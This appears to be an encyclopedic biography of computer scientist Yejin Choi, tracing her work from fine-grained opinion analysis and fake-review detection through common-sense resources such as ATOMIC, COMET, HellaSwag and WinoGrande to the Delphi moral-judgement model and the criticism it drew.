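# Yejin Choi: a professional biography

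## Education and early research: Seoul, Cornell and Stony Brook

Yejin Choi (born 1977) is a computer scientist from South Korea who works on natural language processing (NLP), which involves building systems to analyse or produce human language. She became known for trying to give AI systems common sense, the everyday knowledge about causes, objects and motives that people rarely state, and for studying whether machines can make moral judgements. As of November 2026, she is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and a senior fellow of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). She and the Stanford computer scientist Carlos Guestrin run Noeri, a company that helps other firms build specialised AI systems from their own data. Noeri launched on 16 November 2026 with $110 million from investors, as Dina reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia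 for self-improving AI* (2026).

Choi's career has coincided with the rise of language models, systems that learn from text to predict what comes next and so can write and answer questions. The builders of the largest models have relied on scaling, which means adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Choi doubts that scaling is enough. In Morrison's Stanford profile, *David, Goliath, and the future of AI*, she says of her choice of research, "I was a bit of a contrarian." Disputes about scaling often concern results on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare systems with each other and with people.

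Several of Choi's titles carry a donor's name. One was the Wissner-Slivka Chair at the University of Washington, an endowed chair, which is a professorship funded by a named gift. Holding one does not make a professor head of the department. The dates of the chairs below come from Choi's own web page. Her biography on Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* page describes her research leadership roles at NVIDIA, the chip maker, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as past positions.

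| Dates | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doctorate | Seoul National University | Bachelor's degree in computer science |
| Before the doctorate | Microsoft | Job she left to study AI |
| To 2010 | Cornell University | Doctoral student |
| After the doctorate, still there in 2013 | Stony Brook University | Assistant professor |
| To 2024 | University of Washington | Professor; Brett Helsel Career Development Professorship 2020–23, Wissner-Slivka Chair 2023–24 |
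| From 2018 (past role) | Ai2 | Research leader; senior research manager in 2021 |
| Past role by November 2026 | NVIDIA | Research leader |
| Since 2024 | Stanford University | Dieter Schwarz Foundation Professor; senior fellow at HAI |
| 2026 | Noeri | Co-founder and co-chief executive |

### From Microsoft to a doctorate on opinions

Choi studied computer science in Seoul because, as she told Morrison, she "wanted to become a hacker". She later gave up a stable job at Microsoft for a doctorate in artificial intelligence, though many colleagues told her this made little sense. She explained that she felt like an outsider and half expected to fail, which freed her from having to succeed: "I might as well do what I want to do." She gave this account long after the decision had proved successful, so it may make her reasoning sound simpler than it was.

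At Cornell she worked under Claire Cardie, an NLP researcher, and finished in 2010 with a thesis called *Fine-grained opinion analysis: structure-aware approaches*. A coarse system reads a whole review or article and labels it positive or negative. Fine-grained analysis works inside the sentence. Take this one:

*The mayor strongly opposes the new stadium, but local shopkeepers rather like it.*

A program that only counts favourable and unfavourable words might classify the sentence as mixed, which is true but of little use. The sentence contains two opinions about the stadium. The mayor's is negative and forceful, as "strongly opposes" indicates, while the shopkeepers' is positive and mild. To find the subject of the second opinion, the program has to determine that "it" means the stadium. It must also match each opinion to the right holder, since swapping the mayor and the shopkeepers would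 reverse their positions without changing the word counts.

Choi and Cardie worked with Ellen Riloff and Siddharth Patwardhan of the University of Utah on identifying the holder of an opinion in *Identifying Sources of Opinions with Conditional Random Fields and Extraction Patterns* (2005). Other systems of the time could already determine whether an opinion was positive and how strong it was. The paper combined two techniques. The first was a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels all the words of a sentence together, so that the label for "local" can depend on the label for "shopkeepers". The second was a variation of AutoSlog, Riloff's program for learning extraction patterns. In the stadium sentence, a useful pattern would be "X opposes", where whatever fills the X is probably a source.

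The system reached an F-measure of 69.4 out of 100, a score that combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the true answers it finds. In 2006 a follow-up system also extracted opinion expressions and the links between expressions and sources. Its F-measure for sources was 78.1 on the same collection of texts. The gain makes sense because recognizing "strongly opposes" as a likely opinion expression can help a program find who is doing the opposing. These links are the kind of structure the thesis title refers to.

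### The fake hotel reviews

Choi's best-known project with her Cornell colleagues studied fabricated opinions. A 2011 Newswise release describes her as a recent doctoral graduate, though the project's paper still gives Cornell as her address.

Earlier researchers had lacked a reliable supply of fake reviews. Some treated duplicate reviews as the deceptive ones, a method that catches only people who reuse text. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid people to write fakes. They chose the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on TripAdvisor and recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker could submit only one review, for one dollar, and was told to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review that seemed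 to come from a guest. After about two weeks the team had 400 fakes, 20 for each hotel.

For the truthful half, they collected all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They discarded 3,130 reviews with fewer than five stars, 41 in other languages, 75 that were too short, and 1,607 by first-time reviewers, whom the team thought more likely to be spammers. From the remaining 2,124, they drew 400 whose lengths matched those of the fakes, because otherwise a program might have scored well just by counting words.

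Three undergraduates tried to identify the fakes among 160 of the reviews, half of which were fake, and judged 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 per cent correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and only the best of the three did better than that by a statistically significant margin. All three tended to judge reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12 per cent of them fake. Three readers is a very small sample, but the result agrees with decades of research showing that people are poor at spotting lies.

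The team then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups. The main type was a linear support vector machine, which decides by the rule

$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}(\vec{w} \cdot \vec{x} + b)$$

Here $\vec{x}$ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the review, such as how often each word occurs. The list $\vec{w}$ holds a learned weight for each feature, and $b$ is a constant. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and $b$, and uses the sign of the total to classify the review as truthful or deceptive. The researchers trained the classifier on reviews of 16 hotels and tested it on reviews of the other four, then rotated the hotels until each had been used for testing, so it was never tested on a hotel from its training data. They varied the choice of features between experiments.

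| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech (shares of nouns, verbs, pronouns and so on) | 73.0% |
| 80 psychological word categories from LIWC, a text-analysis program | 76.8% |
| Single words | 88.4% |
| Single words and word pairs | 89.6% |
| Single words, word pairs and LIWC categories | 89.8% |

The last figure is the famous one, but the psychological features added almost nothing to it, and the difference between 89.6 and 89.8 is not statistically significant. Most of the accuracy came from the words themselves. "Bathroom", "floor", "small", "location" and the dollar sign pointed to a real guest, while "my husband", "vacation", "luxury" and the name "Chicago" pointed to a fake. Ott and colleagues connect this to evidence that liars struggle to invent spatial detail. People who have never seen the room write about the trip and their companions instead. The fakes also resembled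 imaginative writing in using more verbs and pronouns.

Two of the findings contradicted earlier research, in which liars said "I" less and used more negative words. These liars said "I" more, perhaps to sound as if they had been there, and used positive language because their task was to praise a hotel. Choi and her coauthors concluded that the signs of a lie depend on its setting and purpose, and that a universal list of cues is the wrong way to detect lies.

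That conclusion also limits their result. A classifier that has learned to treat "Chicago" and "vacation" as signs of deception in flattering reviews of Chicago hotels may do poorly on reviews of a restaurant, or on a rival's malicious one-star review. The authors proposed testing negative reviews and other subjects next. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* and *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, both cited in *Voting for Deceptive Opinion Spam Detection* (2014), later took up these questions.

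The fake and truthful reviews also came from different groups of writers. Workers paid one dollar each wrote the fakes, while experienced TripAdvisor users wrote the truthful reviews, so the classifier may have partly detected differences between the two groups rather than between lying and honesty. Professional spammers might write differently from both groups, and the study included no machine-written text. No one could confirm that all 400 "truthful" reviews were honest.

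The even split between genuine and fake reviews also matters. If only 50 reviews in 1,000 were fake and the classifier kept its accuracy of 89.8 per cent on both kinds, it would catch about 45 fakes but wrongly flag about 97 genuine reviews. About two-thirds of the reviews it flagged would therefore be genuine. Choi and her co-authors anticipated this problem and suggested that a working system should aim for fewer false alarms.

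The data set was still the first large public one of its kind, and it gave other researchers a benchmark. In 2021 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for NLP, gave the paper its Test-of-Time Award, making it one of two winners from 2011 (ACL, 2021).

### Stony Brook: putting pictures into words

As an assistant professor at Stony Brook University in New York State, Choi joined the computer-vision researchers Tamara and Alexander Berg in a project to make computers describe photographs. Most earlier systems found a similar picture with a caption, or a related document, and reused the text. These descriptions read naturally but often missed what was in the photograph. The Stony Brook group built a system that composed each sentence from scratch, and presented it in the 2011 paper *Baby talk*.

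The longer journal version, Kulkarni, Premraj and colleagues' *BabyTalk*, sets out the procedure. Detectors first search the image for things, such as a dog or a bus, and for what the authors call stuff, such as grass or sky. Other classifiers propose an attribute for each region ("green", "furry"), and a further set of functions proposes a preposition for each pair of regions ("near", "on"). Many of these guesses are wrong. To choose among them the system uses a conditional random field, the same family of model as in Choi's 2005 paper, and scores every combination of labels as a whole:

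$$E = \sum_{i} F_i + \frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{ij} G_{ij}$$

$F_i$ scores a single object with its attribute, and $G_{ij}$ scores a pair of objects with the preposition between them. A picture with $N$ objects has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the fraction in front keeps the pair scores from outweighing the object scores when there are many objects.

Choi's field contributes to the scores $F$ and $G$, which come partly from the image and partly from large collections of text that show how people usually combine words. If the vision software rates "green" and "furry" about equally likely for a patch of lawn, the text statistics favour "green", because people write about green grass. The group used text because learning the same patterns from photographs would have required a daunting number of labelled images. They labelled only 100 images by hand, to set the balance between the two kinds of evidence.

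With the labels fixed, the system wrote its sentences, one of which begins, "This picture shows one person, one grass, one chair, and one potted plant." Phrases like "one grass" are unnatural, and the researchers acknowledged that borrowed captions might sound more natural. In their evaluations, though, BabyTalk's descriptions were more faithful to the particular image. *Gray sheep, golden cows, and everything in between* (2021), an article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, describes a sheep that the system correctly placed "by the gray road". In it, Choi says that few researchers had then studied how to match language with vision.

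Neural networks later produced far more fluent captions. *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes them as generally more natural and accurate than captions from the older fill-in-the-slot methods, but less closely tied to what the image contained. It combines the two approaches by having a network write a sentence with gaps, which object detectors then fill. In 2021, the 2011 paper won the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honours ten-year-old papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. A paper on recognising human poses also won that year, according to the IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *Longuet-Higgins Prize* page.

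Choi and the Bergs won the 2013 Marr Prize for work on a related problem. The University of North Carolina, where the Bergs had moved, calls the prize one of the most prestigious honours in computer vision. Vision software had begun to recognise thousands of categories, and its labels were becoming increasingly technical. A program might correctly label a sea animal *grampus griseus* when almost anyone would call it a "dolphin". Psychologists call the everyday word the entry-level category. In *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*, Ordonez, Deng and colleagues (2013) tried to predict this word.

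Moving up one level in a dictionary of categories does not always give the program the word people would use. "Bird" is a good name for a sparrow but a poor one for a penguin. People also call a rhea, a large flightless South American bird, an ostrich, although zoologically it is not one. The researchers' explanation is that "encyclopedic knowledge is different from common sense knowledge". To find out which words people use, they showed pictures of 500 concepts to online workers, with eight workers for each concept. For 447 of the concepts, at least three of the eight chose the same word.

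One of their methods used language alone. For a technical category $v$, it picks the broader term $w$ that maximises

$$\phi(w) - \lambda\,\psi(w,v)$$

where $\phi(w)$ measures how common the word is on the web and $\psi(w,v)$ how far it lies from the original category in WordNet, a large database that arranges words by meaning. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. If it is too low, the program drifts towards terms as vague as "entity", and if it is too high the program clings to the Latin. Another method learned from a million captioned photographs which nouns people use when certain objects are in view. When predicting names for new images, the group's models came much closer to people's choices than an earlier system by Jia Deng, one of the co-authors, which retreated to a broader category whenever it was unsure.

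Both methods got the rhea wrong. The method based on word counts gave "bird", and the one trained on photographs gave "grass", presumably because rheas tend to stand on it.

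## Teaching machines common sense at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute

Common sense became Choi's main subject after she left Stony Brook for the University of Washington. This is knowledge so obvious that people rarely state it. For example, a person looking at a photograph of a rhea might not know the bird's name, but would hardly call it "grass". Choi joined the university's Allen School in 2014, according to the school's *Go ahead and take that adventurous route* (2022). From 2018 she also worked at Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, where she led Mosaic, its project on common sense. At the university she held the Brett Helsel chair and then the Wissner-Slivka chair before she left for Stanford in 2024.

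Sources differ on her title at Ai2. In 2022, the Allen School's article and the author's note to her *Dædalus* essay *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* both gave it as "senior research manager". By August 2023 she was "senior research director" in TED Radio Hour's *The not-so-intelligent side of artificial intelligence*, and the physicist Sean Carroll used the same title in his podcast episode *Yejin Choi on AI and Common Sense*. A promotion in between would explain the difference. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, who interviewed her for *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?* (2024), introduced her as "the chair of computer science" at Washington, probably because he misread her endowed chair.

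Common sense was an unfashionable topic when Choi took it up. In her April 2023 TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, she recalled people telling her group that it belonged to the 1970s and 1980s, that it would never work, and that they should not use the word if they wanted to be taken seriously. Earlier researchers had tried to write common sense down as rules in formal logic. Choi thinks this failed because everyday reasoning consists mostly of guesses that new information can overturn. Her example is a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters running through a tunnel. Viewers see a hostile monster chasing a frightened one, although the two faces are identical. If they learned that the monsters were practising a dance, they would drop that interpretation. In her view, attaching probabilities to the rules does not solve the problem, because somebody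 still has to write rules for every possible situation. Her group instead wrote common-sense facts in ordinary language.

### ATOMIC

In *ATOMIC* (2018), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues presented a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items. Each link joins an everyday event to a likely cause, effect or description. People seldom write down what everyone already knows, so the team could not simply collect these facts from the web and instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write them.

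The team started with 24,313 short event phrases from stories, books, lists of common word sequences and a dictionary of idioms. They replaced the people in each phrase with "PersonX" and "PersonY". When a phrase referred to people more than once, three workers decided whether the references were to the same person, since "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" have different consequences. Up to three workers then answered each question about an event in their own words, giving up to four answers each. The questions covered nine relations.

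| Relation | Event | Entry in ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|
| What X intended | X makes Y's coffee | to be helpful |
| What X needed to do first | X makes Y's coffee | put the coffee in the filter |
| What X wants to do next | X makes Y's coffee | add cream and sugar |
| What happens to X | X makes Y's coffee | gets thanked |
| What X is like | X makes Y's coffee | helpful, deferential |
| How X feels | X pays Y a compliment | good |
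| How others feel | X makes Y's coffee | appreciative, grateful |
| What happens to others | X pays Y a compliment | Y smiles |
| What others want to do next | X pays Y a compliment | return the compliment |

The finished graph contained 877,108 links. Sap and colleagues asked other workers to check a sample of the entries, and the workers judged 86.2 per cent of them valid.

### COMET

However many entries people write, the next event may be missing. In *COMET* (2019), Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues used ATOMIC as teaching material for a language model that could fill the gaps. They started with OpenAI's original GPT, which had already learned from a large collection of books, and trained it further on ATOMIC's links. Each training example supplies an event and a relation, and the model has to produce the answer. For the coffee event and the relation "needed to do first", the target would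 be "put the coffee in the filter". Training reduces the quantity

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the sum runs only over the words of the answer. Here $x_t$ is one of those words and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, meaning the event, the relation and the answer so far. If the model gives the correct next word a low probability, $\mathcal{L}$ rises, and training adjusts the parameters to bring it down.

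The trained model can respond to events that nobody entered into ATOMIC. Choi gives the example "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", her answer to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had criticised the common sense of language models. Although ATOMIC contained nothing about stacking kindling, a version of COMET predicted that Gary wanted "to start a fire" and had first needed "to get a lighter". The first prediction is right. Choi also counts the second as correct, though it is a little odd because Gary already has matches.

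Bosselut and colleagues tested COMET on 100 events from outside the training data and had five workers judge each output. The workers accepted 77.5 per cent of its first answers, compared with 86.2 per cent of human-written entries. COMET did best on how X would feel (92.2 per cent) and worst on what would happen to X (53 per cent). When it had to give ten answers to each question, the average fell to about 56 per cent, partly because "none" was often the right answer and could appear only once in each list.

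Some of COMET's knowledge came from the text GPT was first trained on. An identical network trained only on ATOMIC scored about 50 per cent on the ten-answer test. In a random sample of outputs, COMET predicted that someone who commits a murder will want "to hide the body", which the raters found plausible. It also predicted that someone who "spoils somebody rotten" intends "to be mean", which suggests that it processed the idiom literally.

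In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) enlarged the graph to 1.33 million links and 23 relations. The additions included the uses of objects (a popcorn bucket can hold popcorn or serve as a hat) and obstacles to plans, such as an allergy that stops someone adopting a cat. To test whether making language models larger gives them common sense, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, with a COMET model less than a four-hundredth of its size. Human judges rated GPT-3's answers about 12 percentage points lower than COMET's. The comparison favoured COMET, which had trained on the graph, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples of the task. The result shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can help a model outperform a much larger one on a particular task, but it is weaker evidence of how much GPT-3 knew.

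### Building tests that models fail

Choi's group also built benchmarks of common sense. In SWAG, one of their early tests, a model read a description of a scene from a video and had to choose which of four endings came next. Google's model BERT soon scored more than 86 per cent, close to the human score of 88. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues investigated how it did so. When they gave BERT only the four endings, it still chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time. People had written the real endings and a weak language model had written the false ones, so BERT could often identify the human-written ending without the scene.

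HellaSwag was their attempt to remove that shortcut. Its 70,000 problems came from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. A stronger model, GPT, wrote large numbers of false endings. The team then repeated a cycle they called adversarial filtering:

1. Split the problems at random into two parts.
2. Train BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. Use it on the other part, and replace the false endings it easily detects with new ones.
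4. Split the problems again and repeat until BERT stops getting worse.

Human workers then threw out false endings that seemed realistic. The rest were meant to be nonsense that a machine would choose as the right answer. One, for example, tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People chose the right ending 95.6 per cent of the time, and BERT, the best model, did so 47.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

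WinoGrande, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), enlarged an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which had only 273 problems. In a typical problem, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model must work out what "it" refers to. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Models had scored about 90 per cent on a version of this test, and the team suspected that the models were using accidental clues. They asked online workers to write new pairs of sentences, each built around a word from a random WikiHow article to keep the topics varied. Other workers checked the results and kept 53,000 problems.

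The next step was a filter called AFLite. It turns each problem into a list of numbers, using a language model called RoBERTa, and trains 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 problems. Every classifier then predicts the answers to the problems outside its sample. Each problem $e$ receives the score

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } e}{\text{all predictions for } e}$$

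A high score means that even a crude method can find the answer. In each round, the filter removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring problems that scored at least 0.75. One pair it removed concerned a monkey who played with balls and ignored blocks because "he found them exciting", or in the other version "dull". A program can match the pleasant word to the object the monkey liked without any information about monkeys or toys. The filter left 12,282 problems. People answered 94 per cent correctly, and the best models between 59.4 and 79.1 per cent, depending on how many training examples they received.

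### How models caught up

Both gaps nearly closed within three years. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports that a model called UNICORN reached 93.9 per cent on HellaSwag in March 2021. Its makers had trained T5, a large Google model, on several common-sense benchmarks at once. UNICORN had reached 91.2 per cent on WinoGrande by January 2022.

| Benchmark | People | Best model at release, 2019 | UNICORN |
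|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 47.3% | 93.9% (March 2021) |
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | 79.1% | 91.2% (by January 2022) |

GPT-4 later scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande with only a few examples to guide it, whereas UNICORN had trained on the benchmark's own data. Whether such scores indicate common sense was already in dispute. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), the source of UNICORN's WinoGrande figure, says the result came "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". The paper also objects that many of WinoGrande's filtered sentences break the rules of the original challenge.

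More recent research supports some of this scepticism, particularly about HellaSwag. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues removed the question from each problem and left only the four endings. On average, 68 per cent of the models' answers stayed the same. All ten models in one comparison answered the same 18 per cent of problems correctly from the endings alone. Zellers and colleagues had found the same fault in SWAG. BERT mistook GPT's false endings for real ones in 2019, but newer models can detect their clumsy wording. One false ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. An automated check found implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1 per cent of the problems.

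Seeing the question still helps: the strongest version of Qwen 2.5 in this study, with 32 billion parameters, chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time with the question and 62 per cent without it. A high HellaSwag score therefore reflects both some grasp of the situation and an ability to spot bad writing, and the score alone does not show how much each contributes.

WinoGrande held up better when Chizhov and colleagues removed the context, because accuracy fell to 49.8 per cent, where guessing gives 50. But the model they used had scored only 58.9 per cent with the context, so its accuracy had little room to fall. *WinoWhat* (2025), by Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, reworded WinoGrande's sentences so that the gap came at the end, which should make no difference to anyone who understands them. Every model did worse on the reworded sentences, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from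 78 to 70 per cent. The researchers found that memorised test questions explained very little of the drop.

Part of the drop may come from the method, though. On the original sentences the researchers compared how probable the words after the gap were, while on the new ones they compared the probabilities of the two answers themselves. Google's Gemma 2 27B also scored only 66 per cent on the original sentences under their procedure, compared with the 83.7 that Google had reported. The drop is consistent enough to suggest that WinoGrande scores overstate these models' ability, but its exact size is uncertain.

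### The dispute over scale

Choi has several arguments against relying on scale. In the *Dædalus* essay, she accepts that models such as GPT-3 are a strong foundation but objects to using them as they are. They produce text from left to right, whereas everyday explanation often works backwards from an outcome to its cause, which philosophers call abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. Her group's DeLorean program, named after the time machine in *Back to the Future*, is meant to add this backward reasoning. Given the beginning and end of a story, it drafts a middle and revises it repeatedly, working forwards from the beginning and backwards from the end, without retraining the underlying language model.

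In her TED talk, Choi gave the example of asking how long 30 items of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five items took five hours. GPT-4's answer was 30 hours, the result of multiplying, where a person would realise that clothes dry side by side. She expected "scale optimists" to reply that more training examples would fix such mistakes, but questioned why those should be needed, since people answer correctly without practising on similar questions and children learn common sense without reading a trillion words. She called giving AI true common sense a moonshot, and said that nobody could reach the Moon by making the world's tallest building an inch taller at a time.

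Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected on stage that recent progress had felt much faster than that. The benchmark results support him, as does some evidence from Choi's own group. In her essay she reports that researchers had used GPT-3 to generate a new version of ATOMIC that beat the human-written one in scale, quality and diversity. GPT-3 could hardly have done that if it had learned little about everyday life. Even the reworded WinoGrande sentences offer some evidence that scale helps, since Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 58, 62 and 70 per cent on them. The largest model did as well on the reworded sentences as the smallest had done on the originals.

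Choi's reply to this objection concerns what later happened to the laundry question. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tells the story in verse in *Whack-A-Mole*, which he dedicated to her. By 18 June 2023 the model could answer the original question. Choi then asked how long 20 items would take if five took ten hours, and it answered 40 hours. Two months later it answered that version correctly too. She tried a third version, in which a shirt takes three hours to dry and a pair of trousers five, and asked about two shirts. The model answered six hours. Choi told Strogatz in 2024 that a person who understands how clothes dry does not need to learn each case separately.

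The story is good evidence that a model can answer one famous question correctly and still have a gap in understanding. But three questions from one person cannot establish how often a model fails, and because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the same question can bring different answers. The story also dates from 2023, and GPT-4's trouble with laundry is no guide to what the systems of 2026 can do. The studies of HellaSwag and WinoGrande are newer, but they covered open models of modest size rather than the strongest current systems. They show that high scores on these two benchmarks are poor proof of common sense, but they do not show that the best current models lack it.

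It is also hard to tell who was right because Choi's claim was about scale alone, and the leading companies have not relied on scale alone. As she pointed out in the talk, they also pay people to write examples and judge answers, which she compared to giving a student textbooks and tutors. If a newer model answers every form of the laundry question correctly, the reason might be its size, this extra training, or both. Choi's own COMET combined a language model's training on general text with specially written examples, so such an improvement fits her position about as well as her opponents'.

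Her position has also become milder than the slogans suggest. In an October 2022 interview with Weinberger (2022), *The Seattle MacArthur Fellow who teaches common sense to computers*, she compared computers to parrots that repeat people without truly understanding them. Six months later she told Anderson that scale did produce "real learning", and that nobody yet knew whether it could go all the way. She suggested there might be a right amount of scale, beyond which other ideas would matter more. She told Carroll that whether models understand anything is partly a philosophical question, but that they understand less than their fluent answers lead people to expect.

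One of her objections would still apply even if scale turned out to be enough. She asked Anderson whether people would be happy with very large models that only a few companies could build and own.

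## Machine morality and public recognition

While her group was still building tests of common sense, Choi began to study moral and social norms. She told TIME in 2023 that this work "started with my interest in equity and diversity". Its best-known product is Delphi, a system her group put online in October 2021. A visitor typed a short description of an action, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's rude".

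Delphi grew directly out of the common-sense research and started from UNICORN, the model that had come close to human scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the study, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain that moral judgements often depend on practical facts. For example, a person has to know what a live wire does to judge whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

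### How Delphi learned its verdicts

The researchers trained UNICORN further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that they assembled mainly from four existing data sets. The largest, Social Chemistry, supplied about 1.5 million. Many of the situations judged came from Reddit, including the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Paid online workers supplied the judgements, and most of those whose backgrounds are on record were educated, white and American.

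Delphi handled three forms of question. In the yes/no form, it received a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and agreed or disagreed. The team produced examples of claims it should reject by reversing existing ones, such as changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". In the free-form version, it received a situation, classed it as good, bad or a matter of personal choice, and added a short comment. In the relative form, it selected the more acceptable of two actions.

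The team measured Delphi's accuracy on 1,000 unseen questions. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers assessed each answer, and the majority decided whether it was plausible.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, shown examples first | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |

The researchers conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching. The table only partly supports this, because giving GPT-3 a few examples closed about two-thirds of its gap with Delphi. Much of GPT-3's shortfall may therefore have come from the format of the task. In a related test, Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the data, or about 1,700 judgements, and the rest of the Norm Bank added about six points. UNICORN had probably learned many everyday norms already.

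Delphi was good at adjusting to context. It judged "killing a bear to save a child" to be okay and "killing a bear to please a child" to be wrong. The team wrote 259 situations to test this, and Delphi's accuracy on them was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. When the researchers added a detail to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's. In 74.5 per cent of cases, it also moved by the same amount.

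### The public demo and its critics

Visitors soon found much worse verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily they could get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also called it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking anything. The demo had received more than four million queries by the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) revised their first paper as *Can Machines Learn Morality?*.

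Visitors trying to embarrass a system will find its worst answers, but they cannot show how common they are. The researchers therefore ran a more systematic test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was 6.07 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, with poor and homeless people affected most. It was zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

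Some of these errors may come from the wording. "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be read as a statement of principle or as a claim about life in North Korea, which may well be false. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. But the test uses short, tidy sentences, so a model can have a low error rate on it and still give offensive answers to stranger questions, like those visitors received.

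Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. Some of their complaints concerned the data. Delphi labelled it "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Talat and colleagues also questioned the developers' claim that the judgements were diverse, because of who had supplied them.

Their main argument would apply even to a perfectly representative data set. Choi's group had described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. But answering "it's wrong" to a new situation is a judgment about what ought to be done. A description of people's beliefs can include disagreement, but a guide to conduct cannot both permit and forbid the same act. Where people disagreed, Delphi gave the answer its training data made most likely, and so treated the prevailing opinion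 as the correct one.

Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very accurate, but an ox has a true weight that a scale can confirm. They consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas most people hold it, so a model trained on opinions there could learn to endorse it. Societies have abandoned such views because dissenters argued against the majority. Nobody can argue with Delphi in this way because its verdicts come without reasons, and no one is clearly accountable for them. The workers who supplied the judgements have no control over how the system recombines them.

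The argument is strongest against the way Delphi presented its answers. "It's rude" leaves out whose opinion it is, while "Most of the American workers we asked would call this rude" reports an opinion without endorsing it. Better labelling would have met much of this objection, but it would not settle who is responsible if a company lets such a system make decisions about people.

### The researchers' replies

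The journal version defends learning from examples on two grounds. First, general rules often conflict: lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks a rule against lying but obeys one against hurting people. Second, researchers who write the rules must rely heavily on their own values. Collecting many people's judgements reduces the researchers' influence, though the paper acknowledges that some will remain.

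Choi and her colleagues trace Delphi's method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that studying many particular cases could reveal the principles behind people's moral judgements. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice correcting widely shared prejudices. By that standard, Delphi supplies only the judgements, without the principles needed to correct them. This concedes a good deal to Talat and colleagues, who had said that common opinion cannot serve as a system of ethics.

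On the soy milk question, the journal version cites psychologists who see no coherent boundary between moral rules and social conventions. That is a reasonable defence for including table manners, but it does not cover an allergy, which is a matter of health.

Some of the changes between versions are in the wording. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. In the journal version, its predictions match the labels given by crowdworkers, and the abstract says it predicts the judgements of "US participants". The authors say that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on everyday ethical decisions. They also acknowledge that it has a poor grasp of other cultures. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Talat and colleagues had complained that nearly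 all the expertise behind the project came from computer science, and the later versions list a philosopher, Regina Rini of York University in Canada, as a co-author.

To build an improved model called Delphi+, the team took 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about race, gender or other identities, and paid workers to correct the answers. The share of answers that disagreed with the human-rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

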